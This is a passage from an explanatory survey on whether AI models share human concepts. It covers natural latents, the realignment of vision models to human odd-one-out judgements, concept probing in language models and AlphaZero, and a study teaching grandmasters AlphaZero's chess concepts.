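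Alice and Bob expect completely different outputs, so they are not close in any everyday sense. The example therefore shows that a KL divergence that is small relative to the size of the message is too loose a standard, not that concepts can diverge whenever predictions differ slightly. A partial remedy is to construct a particular natural latent by redrawing each observable at random given the others. This latent changes much less between Alice and Bob, but the general bound for the construction gets worse as the number of observables grows. Wentworth also mentions a version of the theory that avoids the problem by using *Solomonoff induction*, which favours explanations that short computer programs can generate.

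### Do they divide the world in the same way?

Alice and Bob must also agree on what X₁ and X₂ are, and whether a natural latent exists can depend on that choice. For example, a die's bias is not redundant over individual rolls, since no single roll reveals it, but it is approximately redundant over two batches of 500 rolls, since either batch is enough to estimate it.

Other choices remove a shared variable altogether. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, so either particle's position reveals which side both are on. A physicist could instead describe the system by the midpoint between the particles and the distance from one to the other. This description loses no information, but only the midpoint reveals the side, so that fact is no longer redundant.

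Wentworth answers that physics supplies a preferred division, because things interact mainly with what is near them in space and time. This is reasonable for two regions of gas but less convincing for the particles, since physicists routinely use both descriptions. It also gives little guidance on how to divide up a text or a chess position.

### Does a natural latent exist?

An exact natural latent exists only if some variable can be computed with certainty from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and that variable explains all the dependence between them. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) shows how easily noise breaks this condition. If X₁ is a fair random bit and X₂ is a copy of it, the bit is a natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, X₁ and X₂ still share 0.955 bits of information, but every combination of values is possible, so no informative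 variable can be computed with certainty from each alone.

Explaining all the dependence also takes more information than the observables share. If X₂ is a copy of X₁ flipped 10% of the time, the two share 0.531 bits, but a perfect mediator must carry at least 0.873 bits. Any useful theory of natural latents must therefore allow some error.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how much. It calls the part of a concept that one observer can learn only from the other's view the *remainder*. For any variable M and any pair of observables,

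the sum of the two remainders = [I(M; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂)] + I(X₁; X₂ | M)

The bracket is the information M carries about the observables beyond what they share, and the last term is the dependence between the observables that M leaves unexplained. With a perfect mediator, the last term is zero but the bracket is usually positive.

For two noisy views that follow a joint normal distribution, the smallest possible remainder for a perfect mediator approaches half a bit per observer as the views become more alike, but falls to zero only when they are identical. The remainder is also half a bit when Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. Bob's rolls would double Alice's data and halve the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit more information however many rolls she already has. The loss is mild, since without Bob's rolls her typical error is only about 1.4 times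 as large. Allowing the mediator to leave some dependence unexplained reduces the remainder further.

Some definitions allow a natural latent to include random noise. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) proves that whenever such a noisy latent exists over two observables with finitely many values, a noise-free one also exists, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. This matters because the guarantee of translation is cleanest for noise-free latents. Language models helped produce the proof, which a computer has checked. Later work reduced the factor to 96, but an error of 0.01 bits could still grow to 0.96 bits.

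The diamond in the vault shows how a concept can fail to qualify. Let X₁ and X₂ be the feeds from two cameras. Normally, either feed shows whether the diamond is there. If a thief puts a convincing picture in front of one camera, that feed no longer shows this, so the concept is not redundant in this case. A reader discussing Wentworth and Lorell's theorem points out that people often care about things that typical sensors can't determine. The theorem therefore helps least with detecting hidden tampering, which is what overseers most need to do.

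### Some translation or a simple one?

The theorem shows that R is some function of M, but doesn't limit how complicated that function may be. Suppose Alice's concept is a pair of large prime numbers and Bob stores only their product. The product determines the two primes, so Bob has all the information in Alice's concept. But for large enough primes, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

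If an affine stitching layer works, then a simple map exists between those two networks, at least for the task tested, but other networks may not have one. The theorem covers every agent that meets its conditions, though the resulting translation may be useless in practice. A stitch or linear probe can fail without contradicting the theorem, and its success doesn't show that the networks share a natural latent.

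The mere existence of a map is weak evidence about what a network has learned. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proved that an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any network, partly by assuming that different inputs produce different activations. If they do, anything that can be computed from the input can also be computed from the activation, even in an untrained network. The paper's experiments suggest that a map's simplicity is more informative. In a task that required identifying who receives something in a sentence, simpler maps became sufficient as the language models' training went on.

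Under stronger assumptions, a simple map is guaranteed too. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that give each possible answer y, such as a class or the next token, a probability

P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the final activation for input x, and g(y) is a list of numbers that the model has learned for answer y. Many classifiers and language models have this form. Relative to a reference answer y₀, the log odds of y are f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)). If two models make identical predictions, these log odds are equal for every answer. With 1,000 numbers in each activation and 1,000 linearly independent differences g(y) − g(y₀), this gives 1,000 linear equations that relate the two activations. Solving them gives

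f(x) = A f′(x)

for one fixed matrix A. The models' final activations therefore differ only by a linear map, provided that the activations and the answers' lists of numbers both vary in every direction. Language models can meet this condition easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in each activation.

This guarantee also fails when the predictions are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map approximately relates their activations. Suppose two classifiers are almost certain that a photo shows a wolf. The next most likely answer is "dog" for one and "lorry" for the other, each with a probability of one in a million. This difference hardly affects the KL divergence, but the linear equations depend on the log odds of unlikely answers as much as on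 those of likely ones.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, some of which performed about equally well but had quite different representations. They defined a stricter distance that compares models' log probabilities, and proved that models close by this measure have nearly linearly related representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. The theorem covers only final activations, and nobody has shown that human concepts have the mathematical form it requires.

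### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem doesn't establish how many human concepts are natural latents, or whether learning systems will use them. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the empirical claim that the world contains many simple summaries that a wide range of minds will learn. If it is true, a capable AI should learn most ordinary human concepts without being taught them.

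Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect systems to use natural latents. First, a natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains its information. A system with limited capacity that has to predict one part of the world from another should therefore tend to use it. Second, it is the largest redundant variable, so a system that must still work when some inputs are missing or unreliable should tend to track it. These arguments about learning are plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove them.

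Critics who reviewed the research programme in 2023 argued that its mathematics supported the hypothesis less than its advocates suggested. The results at that time mostly described infinite limits, although people use concepts at finite distances. The speed of a rotating gear, for example, matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. The critics objected that the results depended on the choice of variables and did not account for how a system encodes its information. They also saw few experiments, although the programme was meant to test an empirical claim.

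Wentworth accepted the objections about infinite limits and encoding, and conceded that he had overstated some results. He defended the choice of variables by appealing to physical locality. He also replied that he had run small experiments on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory before building a defensible case for it.

The 2025 theorem largely resolves the objection about infinite limits, because its error bounds apply to finite systems such as Carol's 2,000 flips. The objection about encoding remains unresolved, and it matters more to overseers, who need a translation they can compute. Wentworth says, in the discussion of his and Lorell's theorem, that anyone trying to apply it directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". One obstacle is that a network doesn't come with a list of its hidden variables, so a researcher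 would first have to show that some set of activations mediates between two observables.

The evidence that networks converge on broad categories fits the hypothesis, but shared training data could also explain the convergence. A more specific prediction would be a better test. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* predicts that as two observers' views overlap less, their shared concepts will lose whole features one at a time instead of gradually becoming vaguer, and proposes looking for this pattern in neural networks.

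Researchers can also check part of the theorem's conditions without examining a model, because redundancy depends only on the concept and the data. They could cover the left half of each photo, then the right, and ask whether people can still identify the animal. A concept that people can identify from either half alone is approximately redundant over the two halves, but one that requires comparing them is not.

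## How closely do models' concepts match people's?

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that models learn human concepts, but agreement among models can't show whether they do. The models may agree because they share training data, architectures and objectives with each other but not with people.

All the available tests of whether models' concepts match people's are indirect. They compare a model's activations, or sometimes its answers, with people's judgements or brain recordings. Researchers cannot stitch a model to a person, because there is no way to feed a network's activations into a brain and check whether the person still recognises a cat.

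### Measuring human concepts

In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. Over many triplets, the choices show which things people treat as alike. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 kinds of object. To get a model's choice, researchers take the dot product of its activations for each pair of pictures. The pair with the highest value counts as the most similar, and the third picture is the odd one out.

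Suppose a layer has one unit for the colour of the background and one for furry mammals. Its activations are (4, 1) for a fox, (4, 0) for a starfish and (1, 2) for a cat. The dot products are 16 for fox and starfish, 6 for fox and cat, and 4 for starfish and cat, so the model picks the cat as the odd one out. Most people would pick the starfish. If we multiply the second number in each pair by 4, the dot product for fox and cat rises to 36 while the other two stay the same, and the model now picks the starfish. The layer already had a unit for furry mammals, the concept people use here, but its weight was too low.

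Random guessing is right a third of the time. The highest score we can expect is well below 100%, because people disagree. Researchers commonly estimate this ceiling by comparing each person's answer with the majority answer of the others.

In other tests, people rate how similar two things are, and researchers correlate the ratings with the similarity of the model's activations for those things. Psychologists also ask people which category a thing belongs to and how *typical* it is of that category. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. To compare a model with brain recordings, researchers usually fit a linear map that predicts the brain's response to a sentence or picture from the model's activations.

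### Where vision models depart from people

The example of the fox, the starfish and the cat comes from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), Google DeepMind's November 2025 announcement of a study published in *Nature*. Most of the vision models tested picked the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture. The study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), includes new odd-one-out choices by 473 people. Some triplets contain very different things, some contain things from a single category, and some test the boundary between categories.

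| Triplets | Original models | Realigned models | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things in one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models did best at category boundaries, where several came close to the ceiling or passed it. They did worst on triplets of very different things. An image classifier had the lowest score on these, 36%, which is barely above guessing. It was trained on photos that people had labelled, but the labels didn't indicate how the classes relate to one another. Its activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

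This is compatible with the finding that vision and language models agree on broad categories, because that agreement is about which items are neighbours. A model can place cars near other cars without placing lizards nearer to fish than to leaves.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which process both text and images, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models. Learning from language as well as images had therefore not closed the gap.

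### Realigning a vision model

Muttenthaler and colleagues corrected much of the mismatch in three steps. They first fitted an affine map to the activations of SigLIP, a frozen vision model, so that the mapped activations reproduced people's choices in THINGS, including how uncertain people were. A penalty kept the map from changing the model's existing arrangement more than necessary. The resulting "teacher" model matched 61.7% of the human choices in the THINGS test data, where the ceiling was 66.7%.

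Next, they grouped ImageNet photos into clusters using the teacher's activations. They drew triplets with two photos from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's choices. This gave them millions of artificial judgements, far more than they could have collected from people. They then trained other vision models on these judgements.

The realigned models scored above the human ceiling on triplets of very different things, which is possible because the correct answer is the majority's, and a model can predict the majority better than a typical person does. The models also became less certain on the triplets that people took longer to answer. For very different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before realignment and about 0.5 after.

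The gains were smaller for things within one category. The best realigned model scored 62.9% on these, the same figure the paper gives for it before realignment.

The teacher's success is the most relevant result for translation. An affine map was enough to bring SigLIP's activations close to people's judgements, so the activations already contained much of the information people use to compare objects, in a simple form but weighted differently. Some of this information may have come from human language, because SigLIP learned from captions. The realigned students show only that models can learn a human arrangement from examples. After learning it, they were usually better at recognising a new category from a single photo, and they coped better with unusual images.

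### Categories and typical members

Language models match people's categories fairly well, but how well they match finer distinctions depends heavily on the method. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They used an algorithm to sort each model's activations for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured how closely the clusters matched those categories using *adjusted mutual information*, which is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones.

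Every model did better than chance, and scores at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

Shani and colleagues tested typicality by checking whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the one for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" was. The correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. These figures come from the input layer, which gives each token the same vector in every context. The layers that separated categories best matched the typicality ratings even less well.

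Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do and lose nuance as a result. They base this on the models' clusters scoring better than human categories on a measure that penalises spread within a cluster. But the clustering algorithm is designed to minimise that spread, so the comparison favours the models. The weak correlations with typicality are better evidence of a difference, although the distance between two single-word vectors may be a poor measure of what a model has learned about a concept such as birds.

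A study that used descriptions instead of single words found much closer agreement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave LLaMA3-70B a few descriptions paired with words, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They recorded the activation from which the model would predict the word. Sorting objects by these activations put 91% in the category people had assigned. The activations also predicted people's ratings on scales such as how fast or how large an animal is, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 scales.

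Xu and colleagues' 91% isn't directly comparable with Shani and colleagues' overlap score, because Xu and colleagues compared each object with the known members of each category, while Shani and colleagues' algorithm had no labels. Still, the ratings show that a language model can encode graded differences within a category, so a low correlation from single-word vectors is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode them.

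Xu and colleagues also found that LLaMA3-70B matched 52% of people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS, against a ceiling of 68%. It did worst where people had relied on colour or texture, which a model trained on text alone can learn about only from descriptions. Xu and colleagues compare this with studies of people blind from birth, whose knowledge of colour differs markedly from that of sighted people.

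### Concept neurons

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for individual units that respond to a concept. For "cat", they collected 400 sentences about cats and 1,000 about other things. For each unit, they ranked the sentences by how strongly they activated it. They counted a unit as an *expert neuron* for "cat" if the cat sentences ranked high enough.

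They measured the similarity of two concepts by the overlap between their sets of experts. If "cat" has 1,000 experts and "dog" has 1,200, with 800 in common, the overlap is 800 out of 1,400 distinct experts, or 0.57. Across 1,000 pairs of words, this overlap correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.70 in Pythia 70M, 0.77 in the 1B model and 0.79 in the 12B model. Agreement between people was 0.84. Comparing the last layer's activations for single words gave a correlation of 0.25 at best.

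The expert units also reflected human hierarchies of concepts. In the largest model, 42% of the expert units shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". The figure was 0.6% when the researchers paired "animal" with random narrower concepts instead.

This agreement is closer than that found with most other methods, but part of it may come from words the sentences share. Sentences about cats and sentences about dogs both tend to mention fur, owners and feeding, and a unit that responds to those words would count as an expert for both animals. Fedzechkina and colleagues didn't change the units' activity to see whether the model's output changed, so their results don't show that the model uses these units as concepts of cats or dogs.

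### What makes a language model more human-like?

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, compared 77 openly available models with people on 128 objects from THINGS. They asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to x: y or z?" They used each model's answers to build a 30-dimensional map that placed objects closer together the more often the model judged them similar. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each map to fit a map of people's judgements, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

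*Instruction tuning*, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of agreement with people. With other factors held constant, it added about 0.13 to the share of variation explained. Wider layers and a longer context also helped. Larger models did better overall, but size had no clear effect after the researchers accounted for the other factors. Training on images didn't help and may have hurt, although the study included few such models.

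Studdiford and colleagues compared answers rather than activations because nobody knows which layers to compare across such different models, and because people and models could then take nearly the same test. But a model can have human-like activations and still answer questions badly, so instruction tuning might make a model better at reporting its concepts without changing them much. Fedzechkina and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the Pythia models had no instruction tuning and their expert neurons already agreed closely with people's ratings. Comparing activations before and after instruction tuning would test it more directly.

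All of these objects and categories are concrete, and abstract concepts may be harder to match. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how people and 21 language models connect abstract concepts to different kinds of experience. The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.38, where the estimated maximum was 0.97. Larger models were not reliably better.

### Comparing models with brains

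Brain recordings don't rely on what people report. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. In 22 of them, people and a model received the same text, sound or pictures, and the researchers fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the scans. The *brain score* is usually the correlation between the responses predicted by this map and the actual responses.

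López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models generally have higher brain scores, as do models trained on several kinds of data. The middle layers usually predict brain activity best. Instruction tuning raised the score by an average of 6% in one study but made no significant difference in another that compared models of the same size.

The effect of model size is uncertain, because larger models also have more numbers per activation, which gives the linear map more inputs to fit with. One study, by Lin and colleagues, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. With that control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another study found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions of words. Training on more text beyond that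 point improved word prediction without improving the prediction of brain activity.

A brain score, like the accuracy of a linear probe, doesn't show that the model and the person process a sentence in the same way. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also found that models matched people's brains less closely than people's brains matched one another.

Models that match people well overall can still differ from them on particular kinds of meaning. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) recorded the brain activity of a person telling stories in Mandarin and of 22 people listening to them. Twenty other people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the 766 nouns and verbs in the stories on ten dimensions, such as movement, time and emotion. Both sets of ratings helped explain how the listeners'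 brain activity followed the speaker's, and larger models came closer to people. The models' results differed most from people's for animacy, emotion and how social a word is.

### The common-cause objection

Even a perfect match between a language model's concepts and people's might arise simply because the model learned from what people wrote. People describe robins as typical birds and group chairs with tables, and a model that predicts their writing well has to pick up many of the distinctions behind it. Image classifiers also learn categories that people chose, and realigned vision models learn from people's judgements.

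Even if language models copied their concepts from human writing, the match is real, and an overseer who wants to find the concept "diamond" in a model can use it. The source of the match matters when we predict what a model will learn by other means, such as trial and error or data that no person has described. If models share our concepts only because they copied them, the match may not extend beyond what people have written about. If the concepts are useful for anyone dealing with the same world, it should extend further. Studies of language models can't easily separate these explanations, because both predict that a model trained on human writing will share human concepts.

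### AlphaZero as a control

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a system trained without human data. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules by playing against itself, and became stronger than any person. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations, but McGrath and colleagues studied only the network.

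They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has two bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation combines human-designed scores for things like king safety and mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they trained linear probes on every layer at many points during AlphaZero's training. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. A penalty pushed each probe to use only a few of a layer's 16,384 numbers.

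For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probes by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the concept's true value in a position, ĉ is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average of c over all test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses c̄ scores 0. The researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on random target values as controls.

Probes could predict many human concepts from the network's layers, often more accurately than from the raw board. They predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth of the 20 layers. They could also detect whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Detecting checkmate threats means that the network takes the opponent's possible moves into account even without the search.

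Other concepts were hard or impossible to read. Many of these were about pawns, such as how many stand on the same colour squares as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be the limit on how many numbers a probe could use, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

Many concepts started to become readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps, around the time the network's preferred opening moves changed quickly. The probes for Stockfish's evaluation improved mainly between 16,000 and 128,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar results.

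AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from human games, so a network doesn't need human data to learn something close to them. This is the best evidence here against the common-cause objection, but chess makes a match more likely, because people and AlphaZero play by the same rules with the same goal, and the network's input already lists each type of piece separately. Outside chess, an AI and a person may not share a goal or a description of the situation so completely. And because McGrath and colleagues chose the concepts in advance, their probes couldn't find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

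### Concepts that fade in later layers

Some concepts, including threats and differences in material, were easiest to read in AlphaZero's early layers and much harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a different chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in deep ones. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. McGrath and colleagues' simpler explanation is that a chess network has to choose a move at the end, so it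 doesn't need to keep every intermediate result in readable form.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, so memorised openings don't help. Their most accurate kind of probe lost 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. But they had trained these probes on ordinary chess, so the probes may have learned patterns that don't carry over. Probes trained only on Chess960 also did worse than those for ordinary chess, but there were only 240 positions to work with.

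### Does AlphaZero use the concepts?

McGrath and colleagues say their probes can't show whether AlphaZero uses a concept, because a probe may have found something that tends to occur with it. The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation show that a probe can pick up something other than the concept it was trained to read. In all 12 extreme cases in which the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often without giving up a piece in exchange. The probe seems to have responded to the possible capture. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to include it, because a separate part of the program looks ahead through exchanges of pieces.

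Researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from the values of human concepts. Early in training, the number and type of pieces on each side predicted it best, while king safety and mobility became important only later. A human player might improve in a similar order, but this is still a correlation.

Showing that the network uses a concept would require an intervention, which is difficult in chess. Suppose an experimenter wants to change only whether a queen can be captured. If the queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, which changes several other concepts too. The experimenter could instead change the activations that the probe reads, but this might push the network into a state that no real position produces, a problem that Balogh and Jelasity also found in stitched networks.

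## Can people learn concepts that only a model has?

McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in AlphaZero. The program may also have concepts that people lack but could learn, much as a chess beginner can learn what a fork is (a move that attacks two pieces at once) from a few examples.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish machine concepts that people could learn, with effort or a good explanation, from *alien concepts*, which affect a model's behaviour but which people could never understand. If a model has few important alien concepts, overseers can come to understand it even if they don't share its concepts at first. They call the hope that models are like this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything that matters to a model's behaviour, and the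 weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability research cannot succeed if the weak form is false, but they don't argue that either form is true.

Under the strong form, people can take as much time as they need and use memory aids and other tools. A concept that took experts ten years to learn would count as learnable, but it wouldn't help an overseer who has to approve a decision today.

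### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then teach them to some of the world's best players.

They began with the *lines*, or sequences of moves and replies, that AlphaZero's search explores. For each position, they compared the line AlphaZero chose with one that the search had rated clearly lower. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activation t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activation at the same point in the rejected line. They looked for a vector v such that

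v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

and, among all such vectors, for the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This leaves most entries at zero and so keeps the concept simple. (The conditions need a minimum margin in practice, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy them.)

Suppose a layer has two units and the lines are two moves long. The activations are (2, 1) and (3, 1) along the chosen line, and (1, 1) and (1, 2) along the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) gives 2 and 3 for the chosen line and 1 and 1 for the rejected one, so it meets both conditions using only the first unit. If that unit tracked how freely White's pieces can move, the concept would be a plan to free them. For plans that aim to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also added rejected lines that branch off later, so fewer vectors fit by accident.

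The researchers took the positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept only those in which two versions of the program, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, chose different moves. The concepts behind these moves were probably among the last that AlphaZero learned.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the vectors fitted only one position or matched a concept that players already had. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn them. For each vector, they collected positions in which it separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

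The student learned faster from a concept's own positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, it played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. It also improved more on random positions, so part of what it learned was probably general chess skill. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

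The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild the concept's vector from k directions of each set:

novelty = error using grandmasters' games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of all candidates passed both filters.

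The novelty score compares the positions that arise in two sets of games, not what AlphaZero and people know, so an idea that seldom comes up in human play might score as novel even if grandmasters understand it. The teachability filter discards whatever a student network can't learn. The study therefore could not have found an alien concept, and its success doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's new concepts people could learn.

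### Four grandmasters

The learners were four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's lines, but without explanations in words or labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

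| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16, not 7 of 15.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. Here it leaves White better, though White would be losing if the pawn were still on its old square. Players already knew each of these ideas separately, but Schut and colleagues think the combination is new.

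### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

All four players improved, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is weak. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, that average and mix of gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

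The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues had compared their student network with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero lines before the second test. The players may have learned only that the solutions tend to be quiet, surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they consider it less likely in players who routinely look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

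Even a reliable gain would not show that the players have the concept, because a strong player can find AlphaZero's move by calculation or for a different reason. Freiesleben's definition of a human concept also requires that someone can communicate it, and Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. A better test would include positions where the idea seems to apply but fails, such as the queen sacrifice with the pawn still on its old square. Players who had only learned to prefer surprising moves would get these wrong.

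### Do human concepts disappear in deeper layers?

Lomasov and colleagues are more pessimistic, because their probes for human concepts were accurate in the early layers of a 270-million-parameter chess network but much less accurate in the deeper ones. They call the deeper layers "alien", meaning that human concepts are hard to read there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead use "alien" for concepts that people could never learn, and probes for human concepts could not detect those.

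A probe's accuracy can fall from one layer to the next even when a network uses only familiar concepts. Suppose an early layer has one unit for a knight outpost (a square where a knight is hard to drive away) and one for an exposed king, each either 0 or 1. A later layer uses only the strength of White's attack, a concept any player would understand, so it keeps only the sum of the two units. A sum of 0 means there is no outpost and a sum of 2 means there is one, but a sum of 1 could come from either unit. If all four combinations are equally common, the best possible probe for outposts falls from 100% to 75% accuracy.

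The high scores in early layers also do not necessarily show that the network has formed the concept. These layers are close to the input, so a probe may detect the concept from the arrangement of the pieces alone. The scores also depend heavily on the kind of probe. On ordinary chess, a probe that received the activations for all 79 input tokens averaged only 57% to 67%, while a simpler kind averaged 77% to 86%. The more complex probe probably had too few examples to learn from.

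In AlphaZero, some human concepts stay readable in late layers. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the grandmaster study, found vectors there for human strategic concepts that were 90% to 92% accurate. It measured accuracy differently, so the two results are not directly comparable.

The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied is also much worse at Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, than at ordinary chess. So it may really fail to recognise some human concepts in unusual positions, as they suggest. But that failure wouldn't show that unfamiliar concepts had taken their place.

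### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no name for what they were learning. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words for machine concepts. They accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might capture any concept, but point out that people couldn't easily talk about houses if they had to describe one each time. Once a language has the word "house", its speakers can also make "houseboat". A useful new word has to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative. It also has to name something the learner is able to grasp. Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to refer to a concept without understanding it.

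They train such words into language models. A language model looks up a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token in its vocabulary. The experimenters add one new embedding e and freeze the rest of the model. They then write prompts that contain the new word, such as a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer". Each prompt x comes with one answer that shows the concept, y⁺, and one that doesn't, y⁻. Training solves

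min over e of the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where the loss L is low when the model gives y⁺ a high probability and prefers it to y⁻. Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the word out.

In their first experiments, Hewitt and colleagues mostly used new words to teach human concepts to Gemma, a small Google model. One word made its answers more varied. When they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. The new word raised that chance steeply.

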